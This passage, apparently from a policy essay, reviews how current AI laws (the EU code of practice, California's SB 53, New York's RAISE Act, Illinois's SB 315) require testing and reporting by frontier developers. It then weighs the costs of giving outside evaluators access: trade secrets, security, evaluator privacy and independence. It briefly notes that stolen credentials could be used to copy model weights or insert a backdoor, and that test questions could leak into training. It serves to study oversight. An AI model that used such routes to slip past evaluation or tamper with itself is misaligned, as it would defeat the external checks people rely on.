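Current law requires some testing and reporting, but most of it does not give outsiders the records they need to track capability growth. Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Charnock and colleagues note that those who sign must have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Under the 2025 text, they must also run lighter tests during development at points they define, for example by time or training compute. Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to requiring developers to monitor models as they gain ability.

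California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule. State officials can therefore learn about risks from unreleased models, though only from the developer's own summary.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was due to take effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. This rule would not require them to report a capability that grows without causing an incident.

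Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside scrutiny by requiring large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. But these audits don't have to measure how capable the models are, and a year is a long time between audits given how fast AI is advancing.

A developer could fulfil all these duties without showing an outsider its loss curve or its records of AI use in research. Access to these still depends mostly on voluntary agreements. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for new legislation and describes voluntary steps Anthropic has taken towards them.

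### What access costs

Developers are likely to worry most about trade secrets. Evaluators on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and they learn how a company solves problems even if they take no documents. Other industries have ways to limit these risks. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to the bank's systems, and some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest that, under strong enough restrictions, evaluators could in some respects pose less risk than employees, who may be able to move directly to a competitor.

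Evaluators with the same depth of access can often work more securely on site than remotely. Remote evaluators may need credentials that attackers could steal over the internet and use to copy a model's weights or insert a backdoor. On site, the company can supply the computers and control what leaves the building.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators, like developers, need privacy. A developer that obtained their test questions could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. An evaluator who works on the developer's computers has less protection against this. The two sides would need a secure environment where the evaluator can run the test without the developer being able to read the questions.

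Evaluators' independence is harder to secure. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access and uses the free model access they provide. During the Anthropic assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with the company, then received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company.

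Such rules don't address an evaluator's need to be invited back. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. A company can put pressure on an evaluator without making a threat, because it can choose someone else next time. This pressure would be weaker if the law required access, or if a body other than the developer chose the evaluator.

The work also takes staff time on both sides. The developer needs engineers, lawyers and security staff to support the visitors. At the staffing level of METR's assessment, covering five developers continuously would take only 12 or 13 full-time people, but few organisations have qualified staff. Staff who did this work would have less time for other work, such as testing models before release. But OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays" to its research, so preventing one such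 incident could justify a good deal of staff time.

While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that admits evaluators takes on legal and reputational risks that its rivals avoid. Courts may order the disclosure of evaluators' findings, as one ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues mention that exit clauses could let a developer withdraw before publication. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also bias the published record, because the companies with the worst results would have the most reason to withdraw. Evaluators would at least need the right to announce that a developer had withdrawn.
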